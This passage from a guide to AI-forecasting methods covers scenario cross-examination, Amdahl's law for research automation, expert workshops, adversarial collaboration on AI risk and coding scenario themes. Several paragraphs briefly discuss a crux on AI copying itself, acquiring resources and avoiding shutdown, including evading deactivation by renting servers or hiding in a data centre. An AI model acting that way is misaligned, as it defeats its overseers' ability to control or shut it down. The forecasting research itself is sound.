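It is still striking that no team held back at the end. If all 43 games had reached that choice independently, the result would suggest that fewer than about 7 per cent of similar groups would delay. But that rate describes players in a game that ends the same afternoon. A real company has lawyers, customers and a future to protect, and billions of dollars at stake, so the real rate could be higher or lower.

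Role-play is better at producing ideas to test. At workshops Fathom organised in 2026, participants who acted out US–China negotiations concluded that the best time for diplomacy might be while the United States leads in AI, because China would then have the most to gain from a deal. They also found that they couldn't negotiate abroad without first agreeing on a policy at home. To test the first idea, organisers could give the same negotiation to 20 groups, with the United States ahead in half of the groups and level with China in the other half, and compare how many reach a deal.

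A test like that needs a short game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe *decision games*, in which participants read a prompt, answer questions about what they would do and explain their reasons. These take one to two hours and work well online. A full-scale war game can last for days and take a year to plan, so few organisers can repeat one. In games of any length, someone should write down each decision as it happens, the options the team rejected and its reasons, because the ending may depend on dice rolls.

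## Cross-examining scenarios and their authors

A draft scenario usually makes its author's beliefs clearer than the reasons for them. It may describe AI writing nearly all the code at a leading company by early 2027, and research there going three times faster by December, without explaining how one leads to the other. In cross-examination, the author has to supply the missing reasoning so that critics can find the exact step they doubt.

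### Five questions for each step

The examiner should ask these questions about every important step, in this order:

1. **What must be true for this step to happen?** For research to go three times faster because AI writes the code, coding must have been taking up most of the researchers' time.
2. **What evidence supports it?** A test in which AI finishes coding tasks quickly is evidence about coding. It doesn't show how much of the research consists of coding.
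3. **What would stop it?** The company might run short of computing power for experiments, or its staff might be unable to check so much code.
4. **What would you expect to see by a given date?** The author might expect the company to finish twice as many experiments a month by June 2027.
5. **What would change your mind?** One answer might be a full year in which AI writes 90 per cent of the code and new results arrive no faster than before.

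The order matters because nobody can weigh the evidence for a claim until the claim is precise. The last two questions differ because an author whose June prediction fails might only postpone the scenario by six months. Asking both shows how many failures the author would accept before giving up the idea.

It also helps to ask how likely each step is if the earlier ones have happened. The least likely step is usually the one to spend time on.

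Some objections need a different kind of answer. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk from a popular podcast, sorts their premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Two people who mean different things by AGI need a shared definition, and a dispute about how much a company spent on chips needs a source. Whether faster coding speeds up research is a causal issue, the kind the five questions suit best. How much risk is acceptable is a moral issue, and benchmark results won't resolve disagreements about it.

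Scenarios of slow progress need the same questioning. If AI capabilities have been rising for years, a plateau in 2027 needs a cause, and the scenario's author should be able to say what that cause is and when signs of it would appear. These scenarios can escape such questions because a future in which little changes seems to need no explanation.

### Who took part in the CSET workshop

CSET's workshop on AI research automation shows what this kind of questioning can achieve with well-informed people. The participants came from frontier AI companies, government, universities and civil society, and included AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters. Over a day and a half, they discussed how AI can contribute to AI research, worked through several possible trajectories, looked for indicators that would distinguish between them, and considered what governments might do.

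Participants with opposing views included Thomas Larsen, who had co-written *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, who had co-written *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views mostly fell into two groups, one expecting rapid progress to very advanced AI and the other expecting slower progress and an early plateau. They don't say how many participants leaned each way.

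Meeting in private probably made company staff more willing to talk about their work, but it makes their evidence harder to check. One successful machine learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. Readers don't learn his name or how he chose the tasks. The workshop report lists 14 authors and thanks six other participants, and none of the authors' biographies mentions a job at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. One of the six, Jonas Sandbrink, was also one of the nine experts interviewed for the OECD scenarios, so agreement between the two exercises is not fully independent.

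The participants broadly agreed that a runaway acceleration of AI research is possible and that governments should start preparing for it, but they disagreed widely about how likely it is.

### Four models of AI research automation

Toner and colleagues use their four models to illustrate the participants' differing assumptions about how automation would go. Each model has a weak point that an examiner can question.

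| Model | What happens | Question for someone who believes it |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI does more and more of the research, and each improvement speeds up the next | Why would the hardest tasks give way as easily as the first ones did? |
| Fizzle | AI does more and more of the research, but the research yields too little to keep improvement going | What makes new discoveries harder to find, and when will this show? |
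| Amdahl's law | AI speeds up some tasks, and the tasks it can't do set the pace | Which tasks will AI still be unable to do in 2030, and why? |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that AI can't yet do | What new work has appeared since AI took over the last task? |

The explosion and fizzle models can look the same at first. Suppose a first round of automation makes AI systems 20 per cent more capable on some agreed scale. If each later gain is 1.5 times the one before (30 per cent, then 45, and so on), the systems are 7.6 times as capable after five rounds. If each gain is half the one before (10 per cent, then 5, and so on), they are 1.4 times as capable after five rounds and never reach 1.5. The first round alone doesn't show which path the company is on, so supporters of either model should say what they expect from the second and third.

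Scenario authors can also fail to explain how better AI research would affect the rest of the world. Some workshop participants thought it self-evident that an AI system able to do AI research could do most other things too. Others expected developers to need costly new data for each field. Toner and colleagues trace this dispute to two questions: how little data a system needs to learn a new task (its *sample efficiency*), and how far a field depends on experiments that must run in sequence because each result shapes the next design. If a new drug needs three two-year trials in a row, they take six years however quickly AI analyses the results. Where such delays are common, AI could transform research inside AI companies well before most people notice any change, and governments would have some time to respond.

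### Working Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the effect on a whole process of speeding up one part:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time taken by the part that AI speeds up, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. That work now takes 8 days and the rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the other 20 days would remain, so the project could never go more than five times faster.

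| Share of the time that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50.3 times | 100 times |

If AI does 80 per cent of the work, replacing an AI that is ten times faster with one that is a hundred times faster raises the overall speed by only a third. Raising the share to 95 per cent nearly doubles the overall speed, even with the slower AI. An examiner should therefore ask more about the share of the work AI does than about its speed.

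We can also use the law to check the scenario in which AI coding makes research three times faster. Coding must originally have taken up about 74 per cent of research time if AI codes ten times faster than people, or two-thirds if AI codes instantly. The researcher who saved hours on well-chosen tasks gave evidence about *s* for those tasks, but none about *p*.

To estimate *p*, the author could start from a small study that Toner and colleagues cite, which divides AI research into six kinds of work: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing the results, communicating, and studying other people's work. The author would then estimate how much time each takes and how much of it AI could speed up. This would give critics specific estimates to dispute.

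Amdahl's law assumes that people do the same project before and after automation. But if automation makes experiments easier to run, researchers might run far more of them and make up for a shortage of good ideas by trying many mediocre ones. The share *p* can also change. Someone who believes in an explosion expects it to keep rising towards 100 per cent, because AI that speeds up research will soon learn the remaining tasks. In the expanding-pie model, automation may add work as well as remove it. If the 28-day project now needs ten days of new human work, it takes 38 days and goes only 2.6 times faster than the original. In the fizzle model, discoveries could dry up even if AI took over all the work.

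### Evidence that both sides can explain away

The workshop's most awkward finding is that either camp can explain away evidence that seems to count against it. People who expected fast progress could blame AI's trouble with a mouse and keyboard on poor software tools. If AI takes over a growing share of research tasks, they will say that this speeds up work on the remaining tasks. People who expect slow progress can reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so rapid progress on them only brings the next obstacle closer. Toner and colleagues conclude that it may be hard to detect or rule out an extreme acceleration in advance.

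Such replies are sometimes correct, so it is better for the examiner to turn them into predictions than to forbid them. If poor tools are the only thing holding AI back, its performance should jump soon after the tools improve, and the author can say by how much and by when. If the tasks AI has automated are unusually easy, the sceptic can name a harder task and a date when AI will still be failing at it.

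Both sides should also write down beforehand how likely they think each result is. For an observer comparing two views, the effect of a result depends on the ratio of those probabilities:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the first view is right) / P(result if the second view is right)

Suppose an observer thinks the fast and slow views equally likely, and AI then passes some test. If the fast camp had given this a 90 per cent chance and the slow camp 80 per cent, the observer's confidence in the fast view rises only from 50 to 53 per cent. If the slow camp had instead said 20 per cent, it rises to 82 per cent. Once the result is known, the slow camp has an incentive to remember its forecast as higher than it was, so it helps to have both camps' forecasts in writing beforehand.

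### What two opposing camps agreed on

The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out eleven points on which the two camps agree. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, while Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027* with others. According to the attribution note in Asterisk, the magazine that published the article that November, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

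Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen tried at the CSET workshop to find near-term questions on which the camps held strong, opposing views, and were surprised when they couldn't. Much of the article depends on the term "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. Both camps expect AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, with companies gradually handing over tasks as they come to trust it. Both agree that if someone builds and deploys strong AGI within a decade, the world will not be normal at all.

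Their other shared expectations include some that readers can check:

- AI could match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028.
- AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029.
- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029.
- AI will matter at least as much as the internet.

*AI 2027* is a borderline case on the third point. Seven months after publishing it, Kokotajlo had a median date for strong AGI of 2030, Larsen 2033 and Lifland 2035, each two to four years later than at publication.

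Both camps say that nobody has solved alignment, that current AI should not control critical systems, and that developers should be more open about safety. They also agree that a rapid improvement in AI inside a company would be dangerous if it happened in secret, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such rapid improvement will happen.

The two camps still disagree about the long run. Kapoor and Narayanan believe that strong AGI can't emerge from the laboratory alone, because it would need to learn from the real world, which limits the pace. The *AI 2027* camp expects progress to accelerate sharply once AI fully automates AI research. The camps also interpret benchmarks differently. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, whatever the test scores. The *AI 2027* camp accepts that a gap exists between scores and usefulness, but thinks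 it is smaller, and treats some benchmarks as important evidence of how close AI is to automating research.

Kapoor and colleagues make the agreement look slightly firmer than it is. In their heading on benchmarks, they write that most will "likely" reach their ceiling soon, but in the dated version they call this only "possible" by 2027 or 2028. Someone who gives it a 90 per cent chance and someone who gives it 15 per cent could both accept the second statement. Likewise, anyone could say, without conceding much, that they wouldn't be very surprised if AI failed to book flights in 2029. An examiner could ask each author for a probability on every point and see which agreements remain.

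Even so, the exercise corrected a common mistake. Both groups of authors expect to see similar things over the next few years, so those years may not show who is right, as a reader of the two original works might assume they will. The authors are working together on measures that could distinguish the two futures sooner. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's side of the debate, argues that a middle ground with *AI 2027* is hard to find because it is difficult to understand one worldview while committed to another.

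### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether more time and better organisation would help. In an *adversarial collaboration*, opponents work together to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes one that ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023 with 22 people. They discussed the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation doesn't recover.

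The organisers chose 11 "sceptics", who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in an earlier tournament, and 11 "concerned" people, whom they expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10 per cent. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group. The pair summarised each other's views, then looked for cruxes that events would settle by 2030. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when written discussions became combative.

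The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made forecasts on 33 of the most promising, taking about ten minutes for each, and spent about an hour on each of four questions. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
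| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

It's unclear whether persuasion caused even the modest fall in the concerned group's estimates. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the reaction of governments and the public to AI. OpenAI's GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and politicians were starting to respond. A comparison group that followed the news but took no part in the discussions would have helped to separate the effect of the discussions from that of the news.

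Misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle, since in a final survey each side described the other's best arguments much as the other side did. The sceptics stressed that many things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for catastrophe is largely theoretical. The concerned group stressed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment, and competition that discourages caution.

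The design has a serious flaw for judging whom to trust, because participants' opinions were closely tied to their professions. All 11 concerned participants were specialists in the field, while nine of the 11 sceptics were *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent records on shorter-term questions. Several of the concerned participants also had good forecasting records, which helps a little, but two sceptical specialists are too few for a useful comparison. A better design would have four groups, with concerned and sceptical members of both professions. The concerned participants were also recruited largely through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and from the effective altruism community.

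According to Longterm Wiki's *Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a revised, peer-reviewed account appeared in *Risk Analysis* in 2025, with a title that refers to the method's limits. But changing people's minds is a demanding test of the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and about 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some of them said they had learned when each theory holds.

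### Working a crux

A crux can matter to both people in a disagreement and still leave their estimates far apart. Suppose A puts the chance of some bad outcome at 20 per cent and B puts it at 2 per cent, and both agree that a certain event by 2030 would make the outcome more likely.

| | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the event happens | 50% | 10% | |
| Chance of the outcome now | 20% | 2% | 18 points |
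| Chance of the outcome if the event happens | 30% | 11% | 19 points |
| Chance of the outcome if it doesn't | 10% | 1% | 9 points |

Both sets of numbers are consistent, since half of 30 plus half of 10 is 20 for A, and a tenth of 11 plus nine-tenths of 1 is 2 for B. If the event happens, B becomes more than five times as worried, but the gap between them widens slightly because A becomes more worried too. If it doesn't happen, the gap halves, almost entirely because A becomes less worried. They still disagree either way, so the answer may not settle the dispute.

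The table also shows that A and B disagree more about what would follow the event than about whether it will happen. If B accepted A's 50 per cent chance of the event but kept everything else, B's estimate would rise to 6 per cent and the gap would fall from 18 points to 14. If A accepted B's 10 per cent instead, A's estimate would fall to 12 per cent and the gap to 10 points. Disagreement about whether the event will happen therefore accounts for only 4 to 8 of the 18 points, so an examiner should spend more time on what would follow.

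The result looks different in ratios. A's estimate is now ten times B's. That ratio falls to 2.7 if the event happens and stays at ten if it doesn't. Measured by ratio, then, the two estimates converge in the same case where the gap in percentage points widens. Rosenberg and colleagues measure belief changes on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent. Organisers should choose a scale before they see the answers.

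### The cruxes that participants found

The question that most reduced disagreement between opposing pairs was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Rosenberg and colleagues work through the estimates of one sceptic, "Blake", and one concerned participant, "Yael", which were 22.7 points apart. A yes would widen the gap to about 30 points, and a no would narrow it to about 19.

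Combining the pair's views gives a 22 per cent chance of a yes, so the gap after a no counts for more in the average. Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected gap at 21.48 points, about 5 per cent smaller than before. Weighting the two gaps by their probabilities gives about 21.7 points, so the published figure seems to apply a percentage from the logarithmic scale to a gap in ordinary points. On either calculation, the best crux from eight weeks of work would narrow the gap by only about one point.

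The medians for several questions show why those questions worked or failed. In each pair, the first figure is the chance of catastrophe if the answer is yes, and the second is the chance if it is no.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance of a yes | Sceptics: if yes / if no | Concerned: chance of a yes | Concerned: if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or similar finds the dangerous abilities | 1% | 1.0% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 22.8% |
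| Typical superforecaster puts extinction risk from AI at 5% or more | 5% | 1.0% / 0.02% | 30% | 28% / 16.7% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 20% | 6% / 32.4% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% |
| US economy averages 4% growth a year | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% | 25% / 25% |

The medians in a row can come from different people, so they don't always fit together as one person's estimates would. The organisers also calculated the "if no" figures from the other answers instead of asking for them. Each group had 11 people and only ten minutes for most questions, so small differences in the rankings mean little.

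For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. News that respected alignment researchers had become less worried would reassure the concerned group but wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate. Asking this question would tend to widen the gap between the groups, because the researchers will more likely stay worried, which would raise the concerned group's estimates. Economic growth, a common topic in public debates about AI, wouldn't change the median person's estimate in either group.

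The sceptics' low estimates also limit how much they can expect the answer to any question to change their minds. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a 10 per cent chance of later raising that estimate to 1 per cent, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent already accounts for the full 0.1 per cent. Finding the dangerous abilities would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but they gave this only a 1 per cent chance of happening. An event that unlikely may be a poor crux but still be well worth monitoring.

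People may not even agree on whether an event would make catastrophe more or less likely. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a year of global economic growth above 15 per cent before 2070, ten participants said it would raise the risk, eight said it would lower it and four saw no effect. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was coming. Members of both groups disagreed among themselves. Before debating whether an event will happen, an examiner should ask everyone how it would change their estimate of the risk.

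The two groups agreed more over longer timescales. Both thought AI would very probably exceed people in most economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 for the concerned. Their median probabilities of severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, a halved population or very low well-being, were 30 and 40 per cent respectively. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. Much of their apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous was about timing. Scenarios that end in 2030 can't capture that, so their authors should say what they expect to happen afterwards.

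A crux also needs wording that both sides will read the same way in 2030. An AI system might "evade being deactivated" by renting servers and keeping spare copies of itself, or by breaking into a secure data centre and hiding there, which is much harder. Two people who gave the same probability may have imagined different feats, and whoever dislikes the eventual answer can say that it doesn't count. Before recording any forecasts, the examiner can write two or three borderline cases, ask both sides whether each one counts, and reword the question if they disagree.

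## Extracting common themes

Once the authors have revised their scenarios, the organisers look for common themes. A theme might recur because several people reasoned their way to it independently, or because the organisers' instructions left no room for anything else. The organisers therefore need to establish what each scenario contains and then find out why the same themes keep appearing. This matters because many readers will remember only the common themes, and they tend to assume, sometimes wrongly, that anything found in every scenario is likely to happen.

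### Coding the scenarios

*Thematic coding* is a method from social research in which people label passages of text and group the labels into themes. With scenarios, it helps to label four kinds of element separately. The market crash in Open Frontier, one of the scenarios by the Government Office for Science, contains all four:

- a claim: most uses of AI don't need the most advanced systems;
- a condition: *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, become nearly as capable as the best closed ones;
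- a mechanism: businesses switch to the cheaper open-weight models, which lowers the value of the leading AI companies;
- an event: a wider market correction follows in 2028.

Slow Burn also has a market correction in 2028 but doesn't attribute it to open-weight models. The two scenarios share the event but not the mechanism. A coder who gave each story a single label would have to treat the two as either the same or completely different.

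The full procedure has six steps.

1. The organisers split every scenario into its claims, conditions, mechanisms and events, and list the distinct elements.
2. They write a codebook that defines each element and gives a borderline case. Coders need separate answers for "contradicted" and "not mentioned". The Government Office for Science, for instance, warns that a point made in one of its scenarios may apply to all of them.
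3. One person codes each scenario for each element.
4. A second person does the same without seeing the first person's answers.
5. The two coders compare answers, calculate how far they agreed and discuss the differences.
6. The organisers send the themes to the scenario authors for correction.

Kieslich and colleagues used a shorter procedure for their 119 stories about AI and the news. Two of them independently coded 30 stories, ten from each group of writers, and merged their codes. One then coded the other 89 alone, adding codes as needed, and the whole team settled the final scheme in three long meetings. Everyone read the extracted quotations, which can reveal a wrong label but not a passage that the coder missed. With five or so scenarios, a second person can code everything, though this still takes time. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*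 (2025), a study with 21 interviews, required about 28 hours of independent coding and 7 hours of discussion.

Checking quotations with the people who supplied them is useful but not enough, because a theme can be wrong even when the quotations behind it are accurate. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) let the 25 researchers they interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* review their quotes before publication. The organisers should also ask each scenario author whether they believe each element or added it to make the plot work, and what evidence it is based on. Authors can correct the coding but shouldn't be able to remove a theme because they dislike it.

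### Measuring agreement between two coders

Suppose there are five scenarios and eight elements, so each coder fills in 40 cells with a yes or a no.

| | Second coder says yes | Second coder says no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coder says yes | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| First coder says no | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The coders agree in 32 cells, or 80 per cent. But some of that agreement could be luck. Each coder says yes in 55 per cent of cells. If they answered at random at that rate, both would say yes 30.25 per cent of the time (0.55 × 0.55) and both would say no 20.25 per cent of the time (0.45 × 0.45), so they would agree in 50.5 per cent of cells. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the distance between chance and perfect agreement the coders covered:

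kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) ≈ 0.60

Researchers disagree about how much agreement between coders is enough. *Irrelevant carrots and non-existent sticks* (2025), based on workshops about protecting computer systems from quantum computers, treats raw agreement of 80 per cent as acceptable, so these coders would pass. *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), a study of AI personality, set a target kappa of at least 0.60, which they would just miss with an unrounded figure of 0.596. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) requires more than 0.67 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar statistic that also works for larger groups of coders, and they would clearly fail that test.

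Forty cells also give an imprecise estimate. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for this kappa runs from 0.35 to 0.85, and even this range assumes the cells are independent, although one ambiguous paragraph could affect several of them. Kappa also does not show where the coders disagreed. All eight disagreements might concern just two elements, with perfect agreement on the other six. In that case, the organisers should rewrite those two definitions and can rely on the rest.

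Kappa is particularly awkward for common themes, because coders answer yes in almost every cell. Suppose both coders say yes in 31 cells and no in one, and again disagree in the other eight, with each saying yes in four. They still agree in 80 per cent of cells, but the agreement expected by chance rises to 78 per cent and kappa falls to 0.09. The organisers should therefore publish the counts along with kappa.

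A kappa of 0.60 suggests that two people using this codebook will usually find the same elements in the same scenarios. The organisers can use the coding as a draft and settle the eight disputed cells before counting themes. Kappa doesn't measure whether the themes are true. Two coders could agree perfectly that all five scenarios contain a war even if no war ever happens.

Coders often agree more after discussing their differences, but by then they are no longer independent. In *Cognitive Skills in the Age of AI* (2026), two coders of survey answers agreed 57.1 per cent of the time at first and 85.7 per cent after discussion. Revising a codebook can reduce agreement. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, a revision raised kappa from 0.68 to 0.82 for comments on personality traits but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.61 for comments on the overall experience. Organisers should report the first-round figure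 and test any revised codebook on scenarios that the coders haven't yet discussed.

Language models can serve cheaply as extra coders. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of the AI tools that software developers want, used three models to code each survey response with a list of themes that researchers had approved. The study kept a label if at least two models assigned it. Agreement between the models averaged 0.94 on Krippendorff's alpha, but models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes. At least one person should therefore code some of the scenarios without seeing the models' labels.

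### Four reasons a theme can recur

Even perfect coding doesn't explain why a theme recurs. The organisers may have built it in through the question, the scales, the instructions or the choice of participants. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. But the interviews were about that subject, and the team found seven of the participants by searching the literature for terms such as "intelligence explosion". A general sample of AI researchers might have named it less often.

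The scenarios may also rely on the same evidence. The Centre for Future Generations, the OECD and the Government Office for Science all cite the research group Epoch AI for how fast the computing power used in training has grown, so an error in Epoch AI's estimate would affect all three.

The scenarios may also be similar because their authors influenced one another. In their fastest scenarios, the UK report and the OECD paper both say that robots can handle "complex tasks in dynamic real-world environments in many industries and roles". The OECD paper came out four months earlier, and its lead author has the same name as Hamish Hobbs, an external expert listed in the UK report. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between teams that had never been in contact.

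Finally, authors may have reached the same conclusion by separate lines of reasoning. Suppose one author expects power shortages to slow AI after adding up the electricity that planned data centres would need, and another expects the same after studying how long grid operators take to connect new power stations. Either argument could be wrong without affecting the other.

Agreement among scenarios adds much support to a theme only when they reach it by independent lines of reasoning. Suppose a theme has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and a line of reasoning is twice as likely to reach it if it is true as if it is false. Five independent lines of reasoning that all reach the theme would raise its probability to 97 per cent. Five scenarios that rest on a single line of reasoning would raise it to only 67 per cent. If the organisers built the theme into every scenario, it would appear whether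 or not it was true, so its probability would stay at 50 per cent.

To tell these cases apart, the organisers can check whether their rules allowed a scenario without the theme, and trace each author's evidence to its original source. They can also read the drafts that participants wrote alone. If most of those drafts already included the theme, it didn't come from the group discussion, though it may have come from shared reading. Agreement is more informative between people who otherwise expect very different futures, like the two camps in the Asterisk article.

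### Testing the UK's key findings

The Government Office for Science presents seven key findings in its 2026 report and describes them as themes that recur across most or all of its scenarios. It says the findings draw on research, expert consultation and scenario analysis, but does not specify which of these supports each finding. Four of the findings each correspond closely to one of the report's scales, so readers can compare those findings with the scores. On the distribution scale, a low score means that a few companies and countries monopolise frontier AI.

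| Finding | Scale | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Augmented Growth | Transformation Economy | Take-Off | What the scale already assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities will keep rising | Capability | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | Substantial gains, even at 1 |
| The frontier market will stay concentrated | Distribution | 3 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Neither concentration nor open competition |
| Adoption will keep increasing | Adoption | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | Widespread use, even at 1 |
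| Global competition will continue | Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | Strategic competition, even at 5 |

**Capabilities.** All five UK scenarios include rising capabilities, but the scale allowed nothing else, so their agreement is not evidence for the finding. Hobbs and colleagues, by contrast, counted a stall in capabilities as plausible.

The finding has support from outside the scenarios. METR's figure for the time horizon in February 2026 is 12 hours, already well above the four hours or so at which it stops growing in the OECD's stalled scenario. But this measurement can't show that progress will last until 2030. Progress could still stall at a longer time horizon, and none of the UK scenarios covers that.

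**Concentration.** The scale for concentration allowed any outcome, and the scenarios differ. Concentration is strong in two of the five. Two American companies dominate in Transformation Economy, and a partnership between the US government and leading companies controls the most advanced systems in Take-Off. Open Frontier contradicts the finding of concentration, because many companies and countries compete at the frontier. The other two scenarios fall in between. The office had assumed that faster progress would tend to give large companies more control, which made concentration more likely in its faster scenarios.

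The office's evidence about the present market is a better basis for the finding. A few companies lead the field, the largest training runs will probably cost more than a billion dollars by 2027, and Nvidia has 92 per cent of the market for the main type of AI chip. This makes the finding a forecast from current conditions. The office also reports that open-weight models now match closed ones after about three months, which readers should weigh against that forecast.

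**Adoption.** Increasing adoption was largely built into the scenarios, because even the lowest score means widespread use. The office adds that the speed, distribution and extent of adoption will vary, which is true of nearly every technology. It also says that all the futures have barriers to adoption. All five narratives do, but the barriers differ. In Slow Burn, adoption is limited by public opposition, unreliable systems and legal liability, not by computing power. In Augmented Growth, data centres and the electricity grid can't keep up with demand, so building more data centres would help there but do little in Slow Burn.

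**Competition.** Every scenario had to include competition, since even the highest score for cooperation includes strategic rivalry and military AI. The office also expects spheres of influence led by the United States and China. Open Frontier has these explicitly, and Take-Off has rival alliances. In Transformation Economy, access to the best systems sometimes depends on a country's geopolitical alignment, which two coders could easily score differently. A diplomat would also want to know whether rivals or allies agree on safety standards. The finding omits that allies do in Augmented Growth, though with only partial compliance.

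One team wrote all five UK narratives, and some sentences appear in more than one of them. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, for example, describe changes in office work in almost the same words. Workshop participants and peer reviewers tested the drafts, but the five narratives are still closer to one line of reasoning than to five separate ones. The Centre for Future Generations' scenarios have a similar problem, because an internal team developed them with feedback from outside experts.

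### Reporting themes beside disagreements

An accurate common theme can still mislead readers who aren't told where the agreement ends. Seventeen of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues described a similar path in which AI first speeds up coding, then takes over parts of research, and finally completes whole research projects. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, and academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier companies. A summary that mentioned only the shared path would suggest that the researchers agreed about where AI is heading.

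Minority scenarios need the same prominence as the themes they contradict. The Centre for Future Generations draws five themes from its scenarios, including "Non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". Yet in one of those scenarios, Plateau, AI settles into useful but narrow applications. The centre chose the scenarios for their diversity and plausibility, so counting them can't show what is likely. Its better argument is that existing systems are already disruptive, and it gives the example of the language-learning company Duolingo, which requires teams to show that AI can't do a job before they hire a person. The centre may be right, but readers should see Plateau next to the claim.

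Leaving out a minority scenario can also lead to bad policy. A department that accepted the UK finding on concentration might plan to regulate a few large companies. In the Open Frontier scenario, it would face attackers using models that anyone can download and strip of safeguards, and that no company could switch off.

Some themes are so broad that people agree only on the wording. Making a theme more specific one step at a time shows how far the agreement goes.

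| Statement | UK scenarios where it holds |
|---|---|
| AI changes office work | 5 |
| AI mainly replaces office workers instead of helping them | 2, or 3 if Open Frontier counts |
| AI pushes unemployment to recession levels or higher | 2 |
| AI does this and also reduces economic growth | 1 |

The consensus on the first statement is weaker than it sounds, because the statement covers both a future where most people keep their jobs and do different tasks, and one where only half of the workers replaced by AI find new jobs.

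Wording also affects the results Field and colleagues report. According to their abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities *increasingly* for internal use. The detailed results use narrower categories. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep such systems internal, four expected public release and six had mixed views.

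Before publishing a theme, the organisers can ask each author what would have to happen by 2030 to make it false. If the authors can't say, or give conflicting answers, the theme is too vague. Themes about what AI "could" do have a similar problem. The Government Office for Science finds that AI could bring widespread benefits and could cause serious harm, but one plausible scenario is enough to justify each statement, so finding it in all five scenarios adds little.

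Each published theme should come with a list of the scenarios that support it, contradict it or don't mention it, along with the mechanisms involved and the original evidence. In the UK set, the entry for concentration might read: "Concentration is strong in Transformation Economy and Take-Off, moderate in Slow Burn and Augmented Growth, and contradicted by Open Frontier. The main evidence is current market shares and the cost of training."

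## How unequal access to frontier systems and internal data affects results

Organisers can list the evidence behind a theme only if someone is free to publish it. In an exercise on AI, one participant may have used a model that nobody else in the room has seen, and another may know how much of their company's research AI already does. Both may have signed confidentiality agreements. What they know can improve the scenarios, but it can also skew them in ways that readers can't detect.

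### What insiders may know

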